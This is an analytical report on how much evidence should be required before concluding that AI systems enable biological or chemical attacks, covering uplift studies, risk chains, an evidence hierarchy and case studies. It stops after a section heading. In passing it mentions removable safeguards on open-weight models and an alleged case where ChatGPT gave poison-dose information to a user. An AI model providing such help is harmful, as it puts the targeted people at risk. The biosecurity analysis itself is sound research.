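# Evidence standards for claims that AI systems could enable biological or chemical harm

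## What is being claimed, and what kinds of evidence bear on it?

Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could help someone cause harm with a biological or chemical weapon, and about how much evidence should be needed to settle the question. Nobody can ethically test the whole process from intending an attack to injuring people, and attacks are rare, so every claim on either side rests on indirect evidence.

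The disagreement already affects how companies release AI models. In 2025, several large AI developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Two of the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, said at the time that they had no definitive evidence of the danger.

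The same review explains why better evidence is hard to get. Running a realistic study of AI help with biological or chemical weapons, or publishing its results, could violate national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and the results might help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of the relevant data classified, especially data on state programmes.

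### Five claims

The sentence "AI could enable a biological attack" can mean at least five things:

1. An AI system can produce dangerous information.
2. It will give that information to the people who ask for it.
3. The information improves what those people can actually do.
4. Someone has tried to use such a system to cause harm.
5. Harm has resulted, and the system contributed to it.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next, though people often treat it as if it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. This is good evidence for the first claim, but it has little bearing on the second, because developers train their models to refuse such questions and add filters. To learn whether a member of the public would get the answer, someone has to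 test these safeguards. They have improved but remain imperfect, and users can remove them from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

A high score does not establish the third claim either, because the user might have found the same material with a search engine, might misapply a correct answer, or might receive a wrong one. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial with untrained participants and found that the models often gave incorrect advice.

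A trial showing that people perform better with the system cannot show how many people want to carry out an attack, or whether they would turn to a chatbot, because its participants are volunteers doing an assigned task. Conversely, an attempted attack does not prove that a chatbot helped. Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others reportedly used chatbots to look up a toxin, but it remains unclear whether the answers contributed anything, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* (2026), which relayed The Guardian's reporting. Anthropic's five cases of September 2026 are even less clear. Scientists had used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), but legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Without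 evidence of intent, such cases do not establish even the fourth claim.

The fifth claim requires an injury and a causal link between the injury and the AI system. It is not enough that the person who caused the injury used one. But the lack of a confirmed case does not refute the first three claims, since a capability can exist for years before anyone misuses it. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes this with terms from safety engineering. The model's capability is a hazard, which may or may not lead to an event (the release of an agent) and its consequence (the injuries).

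All five claims assume a human who wants to do harm. It is a separate claim that an AI agent might start a weapons project by itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026).

### Better than what?

Most of the research concerns the third claim. Its central term is uplift, which means how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies among its priorities for biological and chemical security, and describes them as tests of how much a model actually increases a would-be attacker's capabilities.

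The baseline for comparison is what the person could do without the AI system, usually with an ordinary internet connection. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) faulted a 2023 exercise for lacking this baseline. Three small groups of students with no scientific training had used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that the technology would make dangerous agents widely accessible. No group had worked without a chatbot, so there was no way to tell what the chatbots had added. When the research organisation RAND ran a planning exercise with 45 people and an internet-only comparison, the groups with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. The models in both exercises are long out of date, but tests of newer models still need a comparison group.

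An uplift figure means little without a stated baseline, and baselines change over time. People in an "internet only" group now see AI-written answers in ordinary web searches, which makes any uplift harder to detect. If a free, downloadable model already gives the same help, a new model adds nothing relative to that one, even if both add a great deal relative to a library.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what already exists without it. It differs from uplift, which is specific to a person and a task, because it also depends on who would use the system and what other obstacles they face. A large improvement at something no attacker needs adds no risk. Material uplift is uplift large enough, by a criterion fixed in advance, to change a policy decision.

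Much of the argument about whether a chatbot can help in a laboratory concerns tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into text. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the examples of recognising the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready and knowing the unwritten parts of a procedure. If this is the main barrier, a chatbot's text should not help a beginner much. The dispute predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) treated it as a "myth" that do-it-yourself biologists would supply terrorists with dangerous tools and know-how. The newer evidence is mixed. Models can supply some of what used to come only from a mentor. Rodriguez and colleagues also found wrong advice, which suggests that missing hand skills were not the only thing holding novices back. This finding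 offers limited reassurance because developers can correct bad advice in the next model. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that tacit knowledge and the natural variability of biological data also make uplift hard to quantify.

The effect of AI help depends on who receives it as well as on what the help is. Here, a novice is someone without professional training in the relevant science, and an expert is someone with it. Suppose help raises a novice's chance of completing some task from 0.001 to 0.01, and an expert's from 0.3 to 0.5. The novice's chance has risen tenfold but failure is still almost certain, while the expert's has less than doubled but yields 20 more successes in every 100 attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes the same point about states, which may get less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, though even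 a modest gain could matter more for them. It treats insiders, people with authorised access to a laboratory, as a distinct case because they can get round verification and monitoring. According to Digi24, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London regards AI as an amplifier of existing expertise rather than a replacement for it. There is no expert consensus on which group gains most, and a result for one group cannot be assumed to apply to the others.

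Dual-use research, meaning research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, complicates the evidence for every claim. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. A high score in virology is therefore both encouraging and worrying, and one can rarely tell from a log of someone's technical questions what the answers were for.

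### Chatbots and design tools

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different technologies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot in conversation. Biological and chemical design tools learn from specialised data, such as protein sequences or genomes, and predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules.

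Peppin and colleagues worry that chatbots might give more people access to information and planning that used to require training, and that design tools might let a skilled person make something worse than what already exists. Evidence about one risk is weak evidence about the other. A chatbot trial with novices does not test design tools. Genome models have produced 16 designs that became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), but these viruses infect bacteria rather than people, and the experiment did not examine what an untrained person could do with such a model.

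The safeguards differ as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguard. For most of these tools, the second of the five claims therefore hardly needs arguing, because nothing is in place to refuse a request. The main protection for the public is the difficulty of using the tools and of turning a design into a physical thing. That protection may be weakening, since AI agents can now operate specialised tools for users who give instructions in plain language, although there is little research on how much this helps novices. Evaluators have also given less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. Most of the numbers in this debate come from biology, and it would be a mistake to assume that they apply to chemistry too.

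### The route to harm as a chain

How much any of this help matters depends on where it falls. A route to harm is the chain of steps by which a given actor, using AI outputs, would get from intention to injury. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, gave this idea a simple mathematical form. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, works with five steps: ideation, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the overall probability is a product:

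P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the actor has completed the earlier ones.

If a process has three steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.2, its overall probability of success is their product, 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts. If AI help doubles the second step's probability to 0.1, the overall probability doubles to 0.01. Adding a fourth step with a probability of 0.98 to the original three lowers the overall probability to 0.0049, and help that makes the fourth step certain to succeed only raises it back to 0.005. In general, help with a step of probability p can multiply the overall probability by at most 1/p, which is 20 for the second step and 2 for the first.

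This is why researchers pay attention to bottlenecks. In the model from *Who Should We Fear More*, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors. Measured uplift may not occur at that step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes biological uplift as large at the ideation stage, where models already score about as high as the tests allow, but still rising on tests of later stages that depend more on skill. If determined people would mostly get through ideation without AI, a large gain at that stage barely changes their overall chance of success.

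But small gains at many steps compound. Walsh illustrates this with data from a 2024 OpenAI exercise in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks that roughly match his five steps. Half had a chatbot and the internet, half had only the internet, and experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Walsh treated the scores as probabilities of success, sampled from them 10,000 times and multiplied the samples across the five steps. The average result was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. An average gain of about 28% per step is enough to produce this more than threefold increase. At a hypothetical 100,000 deaths per successful attack, expected deaths per scenario rise from 500 to 1,700.

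Walsh offers these figures as an exercise in method, and it would be wrong to read them as an estimate of real risk. The scores are for written plans, and they don't measure whether someone could carry out an attack. If the gap at each step could be due to chance, multiplying five such gaps magnifies the effect of chance along with any real effect. Still, the exercise exposes a weakness in the sceptical reading of that study, because a finding of "no significant difference" in a trial of this size is compatible with a threefold difference once the steps are multiplied together.

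The product is also easy to get wrong, because analysts tend to estimate each step separately and then multiply as if the steps were unrelated. If one person in ten can manage step A and one in ten can manage step B, then one in a hundred can manage both if the skills are unrelated, but one in ten can if the same people have both skills. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) encounters this problem with computer attacks, where partial success at one stage changes the odds at later ones, and recommends modelling the dependence explicitly. AI may well strengthen this dependence, since a person who has a capable assistant at one step also has it at the next.

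Attackers can also observe defences and switch to an easier route, which a list of fixed probabilities cannot represent. A critique published by the US National Academies made this objection to the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, an 18-stage probability tree, and called the use of static expert estimates for an intelligent adversary's decisions "an untenable paradigm". The number of steps may also change. Walsh assumed in 2024 that AI could not yet reliably replace a step or make one unnecessary. If AI becomes able to do so, the effect could be large. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the most likely perpetrator is normally a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, the far more numerous weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

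The largest omission is the number of people who try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes the chain in a longer calculation, which multiplies the number of actors by the attempts per actor per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives numbers for one scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a group of at most five. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with operational planning. The number of people able to do it and escape detection then grows from about 89,000 to about 981,000, and the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, if nobody adds further protections.

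A trial could in principle measure the 10%, but not the share of capable people who would make the attempt, which Righetti puts at a few in ten million a year for trained laboratory biologists and lower for everyone else. The result is directly proportional to that share. His 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, which seems fair given how little anyone knows. Two people could accept the same laboratory results and still disagree about the danger by a factor of ten because they disagree about how many people want to start an epidemic.

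### A hierarchy of evidence

No single study covers the whole route, so it would help to know which kinds of evidence deserve the most weight. SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models, ranks evidence in four tiers in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* (2026).

Theoretical arguments rank lowest. They include reasoning from the failures of past weapons programmes, interviews with experts and forecasting exercises. The essay's author credits them with starting the field and attracting its first funding, but thinks they will not persuade anyone who doubts that skill in, say, programming carries over to biology.

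The second tier of evidence is evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, run on a computer. They range from multiple-choice questions to long research tasks in a simulated environment. They have many known flaws, and a test may not measure the ability it is meant to represent. But a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model, while a properly sized laboratory trial costs millions. The author compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which are cheaper than clinical trials and less conclusive. Evaluations can also provide rule-out evidence, meaning evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, if the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability. Wrongly ruling out a capability would do far more harm than a false alarm.

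Real-world uplift studies rank above these. In them, people work in an actual laboratory with or without AI. The author judges only one so far to be large enough, a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site. A trial takes so long that newer models are out before anyone can act on its results. This is a bigger problem for a finding of no uplift, which may not hold for the newer models. If one model does give uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, as a reader commented under the essay.

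Actual incidents and near misses, meaning attempts that could have caused harm but were stopped or failed, form the top tier of evidence. Even these might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attack would not have happened without AI. SecureBio's author expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost capable and got a little extra help from AI, which is the hardest kind of case to prove.

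The ranking is a sensible guide to how convincing each kind of evidence is about real-world danger, but higher tiers don't replace lower ones, because they bear on different claims. Evaluations test what a model can produce, uplift studies test what people can do with it, and incidents are evidence of attempts and harm. The ranking leaves out tests of safeguards, which bear on whether users can get the information at all, because the author restricts it to tests of capability. Apart from actual incidents, the only evidence about how many people would try to cause harm comes from the case histories and forecasts in the lowest tier. Some studies fall between tiers. Anthropic had participants spend up to two days writing plans for acquiring a weapon, with or without Claude, and graded the plans. This is stronger evidence than a quiz because it measures people against a baseline, but weaker than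 a laboratory trial because nobody had to make anything work.

The author considered giving demonstrations their own tier between theoretical arguments and evaluations, since a transcript in which a model gives a dangerous answer proves that the answer is possible. The author decided against it because demonstrations are a way to present evidence from evaluations and trials, and should not replace them. This seems right, because whoever presents a single transcript has chosen it, and the audience cannot tell from it how many attempts failed, whether the advice would work, or whether a search engine would have done as well.

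## What should a documented case have to show?

Real incidents would be the most convincing evidence of danger, but "he used AI to plan an attack" could describe someone who asked a chatbot one question or someone whose weapon worked only because of the chatbot's advice. The ladder below separates these possibilities for a single case. It was made for this report, and no court or agency uses it.

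| What happened | Record that would prove it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone asked an AI system a question | Conversation log | The AI company, or only the user if the model runs on the user's own computer |
| 2. The system gave a harmful answer | Full text of the answer, and a specialist's judgement of whether it was correct | The company or the user; government or university scientists for the judgement |
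| 3. The answer entered a plan | Notes, messages, testimony from accomplices | Police and prosecutors, after a search or an arrest |
| 4. The person took a physical step | Purchase records, seized equipment or material | Suppliers and police |
| 5. The step succeeded because of the answer | Laboratory analysis of the material, compared with the answer and with the person's earlier attempts; testimony | Forensic laboratories and investigators |
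| 6. Harm followed | Medical records, environmental samples that match the material, a court finding | Hospitals, health authorities and courts |

A case can have proof for the top rung and still fail a lower one. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help, gets a wrong answer, follows a textbook instead and injures people. Investigators could prove that he asked, that he acted and that people were injured, but the chatbot contributed nothing to the injuries. Only the fifth rung connects the AI system to the outcome, and no single record can prove that connection.

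Different parties also hold different records. An AI company can see what a user asked, but not what the user did after closing the chat. Police who search a home may find equipment but no record of a conversation. A public statement by either one therefore covers only part of the evidence. Open-weight models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove, also leave the fewest records, since even the conversation may exist only on the user's computer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that, by default, developers of such models do not see how people use them, although a service that hosts a model might.

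A conviction is strong evidence for whatever the court had to decide, which may not include the AI system's role. If the charge is possession of a toxin, the prosecutor has to prove that the defendant had it, but may not need to show where the instructions came from. A guilty verdict could therefore establish the fourth rung without addressing the fifth.

### Five tests

Screenshots are easy to fake or crop, so investigators need to authenticate the records. A log from the company's servers that matches one on the suspect's device is much better evidence, provided it includes the whole conversation. The earlier messages may show that the user was writing a novel, or that he pasted in the dangerous content himself and asked the chatbot to tidy it up. Investigators also have to establish which model answered and who was typing. They need to verify physical evidence too, since a substance may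 not be what its owner believes it is.

Technical questions rarely reveal intent, so evidence of intent normally has to come from other sources, such as threats, a chosen target, or purchases that the person's job or hobbies don't explain.

To show a causal contribution, investigators have to trace something specific from a chatbot's answer to what the person did. Correct information is hard to trace because it is available in many places. Mistakes are easier to trace, although wrong answers are also the least likely to have helped. If a chatbot gave a wrong figure that appears nowhere else, and the same figure turns up in the suspect's notes, he almost certainly got it from the chatbot.

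Even an answer that the person used successfully may have made no difference, because he might have found the same thing elsewhere. This is the counterfactual test, and a little arithmetic shows how hard it is. Let p₀ be the chance that a certain kind of person succeeds without AI help, and p₁ the chance with it. Among those who succeed with the help, the share who would have failed without it is at least

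(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The formula gives the exact share if AI help never turns a success into a failure, and understates it if bad advice sometimes does. In the invented figures used earlier, help raises a novice's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 and an expert's from 0.3 to 0.5. If they succeed with help, the probability that the help was decisive is at least 90% for the novice and at least 40% for the expert. Such figures show that help was more likely than not decisive only if the chance of success with it (p₁) is more than twice the chance without it (p₀).

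So AI help could produce 20 extra successes in every 100 attempts by experts, yet an investigator using these figures could not show that it was probably decisive in any particular success. This is a serious problem for relying on documented cases, because SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost capable. The probabilities would have to come from trials, since a single case cannot supply them.

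Finally, someone with no stake in the case should have independently confirmed it from the underlying records. A company may want to play down its product's role, or play up a threat that its safeguards caught. Police and prosecutors have reasons to make a foiled plot sound serious. News articles that all rely on the same police statement should be counted as one source.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

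Finding out who carried out a biological attack can take years, even when no AI system is involved. In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to US senators and media organisations, killing five people and sickening 17, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Within weeks, the mailings and the harm were beyond doubt.

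Investigators took nearly seven years to identify a culprit in the anthrax letters case. The task force generally had 25 to 30 full-time investigators, who worked more than 600,000 hours, conducted more than 10,000 interviews on six continents and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. Officials spent the first years pursuing suspicions that Al Qaeda was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*.

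Investigators also spent years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute who became widely known as a person of interest in August 2002. He had had access to the strain of anthrax used in the attacks, seemed to know how someone might spread it by mail, and had filled several prescriptions for the only drug then approved to treat inhaled anthrax. All of this had an innocent explanation: he had worked where the strain was kept, people in biodefence often write attack scenarios for training exercises, and the drug also suited a persistent infection he had at the time. A log of someone's chatbot questions could mislead investigators in the same way.

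In 2007, new genetic tests led the task force to a single batch of spores, stored in laboratory suites that Hatfill had never been able to enter. Another researcher at the institute, Bruce Ivins, had created and maintained the batch. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no criminal trial tested the evidence against him. The department concluded that he acted alone and closed the case in 2010. The Los Angeles Times reported that the links to him were circumstantial and that investigators had found no physical evidence connecting him to the mailbox.

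Independent reviewers were less sure of the science. A committee that the FBI had asked to check its methods found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reviewed the tests. Its report *Anthrax* (2014) described them as generally valid but criticised the FBI for not measuring the uncertainty in its results. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion.

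A similar investigation would probably move faster today, because the FBI had to develop its genetic tests during the case and sequencing has improved since. Chat logs with dates and account names might also help identify a suspect. But if the attacker had used a chatbot, investigators would have had to show, besides identifying him, that the attack depended on its answers. That would have been very hard, because the man the department held responsible was an anthrax expert with his own supply of spores.

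### The marginal-risk framework

What someone could have done anyway is also the central issue in judging whole classes of AI models. In 2024, during a dispute over whether companies should release open-weight models, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for estimating their marginal risk. It has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
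2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as controls on buying raw materials.
4. Give evidence of what the models add, in view of that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, possibly with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven published studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity example was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether releasing future models would give untrained people access to pandemic pathogens. It identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but it did not discuss how a lone attacker might proceed without an AI model, or compare the model's information with what was already on the internet. It also proposed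 legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that they would work. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but on its own it doesn't show that the models increase the risk.

The framework does not require a completed attack, since evidence of added risk could also come from experiments. Its acknowledged limits are that it provides no way to weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

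Marginal risk has since become a common idea in companies' safety policies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines a company might compare its model with, and finds that developers' policies do not consistently specify which one they use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

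*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that some policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company use such comparisons to justify releasing a model. This has some logic, because refusing a request achieves little if the user can get the same answer from a rival.

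Small increases in risk compound. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the previous level, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight models, which nobody can effectively withdraw after release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies might each behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

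Other industries use relative standards too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But unlike most new trains, new open-weight models add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. A blunter objection, raised in *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that the concept of marginal risk gives developers an excuse to take unacceptable risks.

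The choice of baseline also matters for single cases. Suppose an attacker needed a chatbot's help to succeed, and any of five chatbots would have given it. Compared with the other four, the one he used made no difference. The same would be true of each of the others, so by this test no chatbot would be responsible, even though the attack depended on having one. The right comparison for finding out whether AI enabled the attack is with a world without chatbots. Comparing the chatbot with its rivals shows only whether withdrawing that one model would have prevented the attack.

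### Incidents and hazards

Public databases have to classify events long before anyone can apply such tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from public sources. The monitor is meant to help policymakers identify uses of AI that may need regulation, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, rights or property, to critical infrastructure, or to a community or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Deliberate misuse counts as use, and near misses count as hazards.

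Whether a case is an incident or a hazard therefore depends on whether harm occurred. On the ladder, a case becomes an incident only at the sixth rung, and only if the AI system led to the harm at least indirectly. The classification reflects how far events went, not how good the evidence is. A foiled plot with complete logs, seized material and a confession would be a hazard, but so would an AI-related risk that could lead to an incident, even if nobody has acted on it.

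The OECD monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* describes groups linked to ISIS and Al-Qaeda that used chatbots for propaganda, weapon manufacturing and attack planning, resulting in deaths and material damage. The monitor labels this an incident. If the description is accurate, the label fits the definition, because the use of AI led at least indirectly to people's deaths.

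However, the entry's summary does not name an attack, a date, a victim or a conversation, so a reader cannot use it to check any rung of the ladder. An explanation below the summary calls the AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitates the harm. That reasoning skips the counterfactual test, since a bomb-making manual also provides such information. The page marks both texts as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views.

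This low bar is reasonable for a tool meant to detect patterns early. Each entry is a lead to follow up, so the number of entries doesn't show how many cases have been proven.

### How much to require

The evidence required could plausibly be a completed harm, a near miss with a proven AI contribution, or a route to harm that researchers have shown step by step without any actual case.

The best argument for requiring a completed harm is that only a real attack tests everything at once, including things nobody can study directly, such as whether an attacker has enough practical skill and whether existing defences hold. Partial evidence can mislead. Peppin and colleagues noted in 2024 that getting information is usually only an early stage of an attack, and that they knew of no empirical studies connecting it to the later stages. They called for analysis of the whole chain, which is a much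 weaker requirement than a completed attack, although an attack would leave no later stage in dispute. Requiring a completed harm risks false reassurance, because an absence of attacks may mean that AI help is useless, but it may also mean that safeguards are working or that nobody capable has tried yet.

One objection is that such a standard is useless for prevention, because no case can meet it until people have been hurt. Also, the better safeguards work, the less evidence there will be that they are needed. SecureBio argues that waiting for certainty until after the event could be catastrophic, so decision-makers should accept more uncertainty in advance than they would when approving a drug.

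Defenders of the demanding standard can reply that a lower bar lets in claims that nothing could disprove. Someone making such a claim can say that safeguards explain the absence of attacks, that the next model will provide the uplift a trial didn't find, or that the next plotter will be cleverer than the one who failed. Any of these may be true, and newer models often are better. But if someone would believe the claim whatever happened, other people have no reason to treat that belief as a finding.

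A near miss with a proven AI contribution avoids much of this difficulty. It involves a real person who intended harm, and nobody has to die. Investigators can also test the claim, and may find from laboratory analysis that the seized material was harmless, or from the logs that the chatbot's advice was wrong. However, if police arrest someone before any physical step has worked, the case has not reached the fifth rung.

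Near misses can make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. A foiled plot might have failed at a later step anyway, in which case it exaggerates the danger. But the people who get caught may be less competent than those who don't, so a run of clumsy failures is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do with the same help.

Showing a route to harm step by step is the only one of these standards that researchers can meet before anyone attempts an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and then estimate what the models add. This makes the baseline explicit and lets critics dispute particular numbers. The result may still be a false alarm, because each step may sound plausible even though no real person would complete all of them, and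 expert reviewers may approve estimates without examining them closely. To check one of their cybersecurity reviewers, the methodology's developers falsified three of the twelve estimates he was to review, along with the reasons given for them, and others could use the same check.

Critics are right that nothing could disprove a vague warning, but a route can be specific enough to test. Its proponents can say in advance who the attacker is, what the baseline is, which steps AI help would change and by how much. For example, they might predict that beginners with a certain model will complete a harmless laboratory task twice as often as beginners with only the internet. If that doesn't happen in a large enough trial, they should withdraw the claim for that model. A route whose predictions hold up can justify preventive measures before any attack has occurred, but showing that AI has already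 caused biological or chemical harm would take a completed case that passes all five tests.

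## What do the recorded cases show so far?

No public case yet shows a biological or chemical attack that succeeded with an AI system's help and would have failed without it. A news search on 4 December 2026 found no such case among prosecutions since 2025 that involved a toxin, chemical or pathogen and alleged AI use. The two closest cases are a poisoning charge in the United States, which prosecutors later dropped, and an alleged plot in India, which police stopped before anyone had made a usable toxin. Because the search covered news reports rather than court records, it would miss sealed cases and many that only local papers covered. But *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, also treats the first major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a future event, and makes nine predictions about how such an attack might happen.

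There is much more evidence for the lower rungs of the ladder. It comes from a lawsuit, an AI company, a newspaper investigation and interviews with former fighters.

### Two poisoning cases

James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, claims that his wife consulted ChatGPT to plan his murder. He has sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The case is Gates v. OpenAI Inc., according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. North Carolina prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in October 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. No court has found that she did anything wrong, and nobody has independently verified her side of the story, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*.

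Even so, this case has more of the records on the ladder than any other involving a poison. The complaint includes screenshots of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly told her how much of a poisonous plant could be fatal. It names the model, GPT-4o, and dates the conversations from about April to at least September 2025. She presented her questions as self-protection, telling the chatbot she was afraid her husband would poison her. The screenshots are one side's selection from what the lawsuit describes as hundreds of conversations. Police obtained the chat logs, a fuller record, according to 24 Kanal's *Чоловік показав ChatGPT своїй дружині*, which relayed reporting by Ars Technica. OpenAI also says it has given information to law enforcement.

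The evidence for the third rung, where an answer enters a plan, is a handwritten note that Gates says he found in September 2025. It listed substances, doses and expected effects, and included reminders to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT. The reminders connect the note to the chatbot, but showing which of its contents came from ChatGPT would require matching details, such as the same wrong dose in the note and the chat logs. The evidence for the fourth rung is the capsules, syringes, scales and poisonous seeds that police reportedly seized.

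The evidence stops at the fifth rung. Gates says he was violently ill for about 72 hours in July 2025, but nobody knew why, and he found the note only two months later. Police reportedly noticed a residue on one of his drink cans and found none on ten cans of the same drink from a shop. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't identify the residue. Seized equipment can show that someone prepared to poison a person, but not that anybody was poisoned. Prosecutors dropped the charges for lack of physical evidence, though they said there was evidence of "extensive research and planning", according to Quinn in *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him*.

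Even if a laboratory had found the poison, the counterfactual test would be hard to pass, because facts about common poisonous plants are easy to find. Gates also claims that ChatGPT fed his wife's unfounded fears about him over several months, and so helped give her a motive. If that were true, the chatbot would have affected whether she tried to cause harm, not only how likely she was to succeed. Uplift studies can't detect such an effect. OpenAI and other AI companies have denied that chatbots are directly responsible for crimes that users commit.

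*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) gives more detail on the doctor in India who reportedly used chatbots to look up a toxin. Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad broke up the alleged plot in November 2025. The doctor, who had trained in China, allegedly turned his apartment into a makeshift laboratory to produce ricin, a plant toxin, on the orders of a handler from a regional branch of Islamic State. He used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to research materials and suppliers. Investigators concluded that he had not managed to isolate the toxin.

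If this account is right, the plot reached the fourth rung and failed at the fifth. But Alexe took the account from an assessment by a company, Indago Technologies, and provides no chat log or court record. There is no evidence for the second rung, because the account does not include the chatbot's answers. The plotter also used a search engine, so investigators would have to separate what he learned from each source before attributing any of it to the chatbot. He also had a medical education, so he was not a novice in the ordinary sense.

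The history of ricin also provides a rough baseline. Alexe cites an Indian defence research institute's count of more than 40 ricin-related plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude and very impure preparations. Most of these cases predate chatbots, so people attempt such plots without AI, and they usually fail in roughly the way the doctor did. His case is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make such plots more likely or more dangerous. It would be more worrying if plotters with chatbots began to get past the stage where earlier ones failed.

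### Five research projects on Claude

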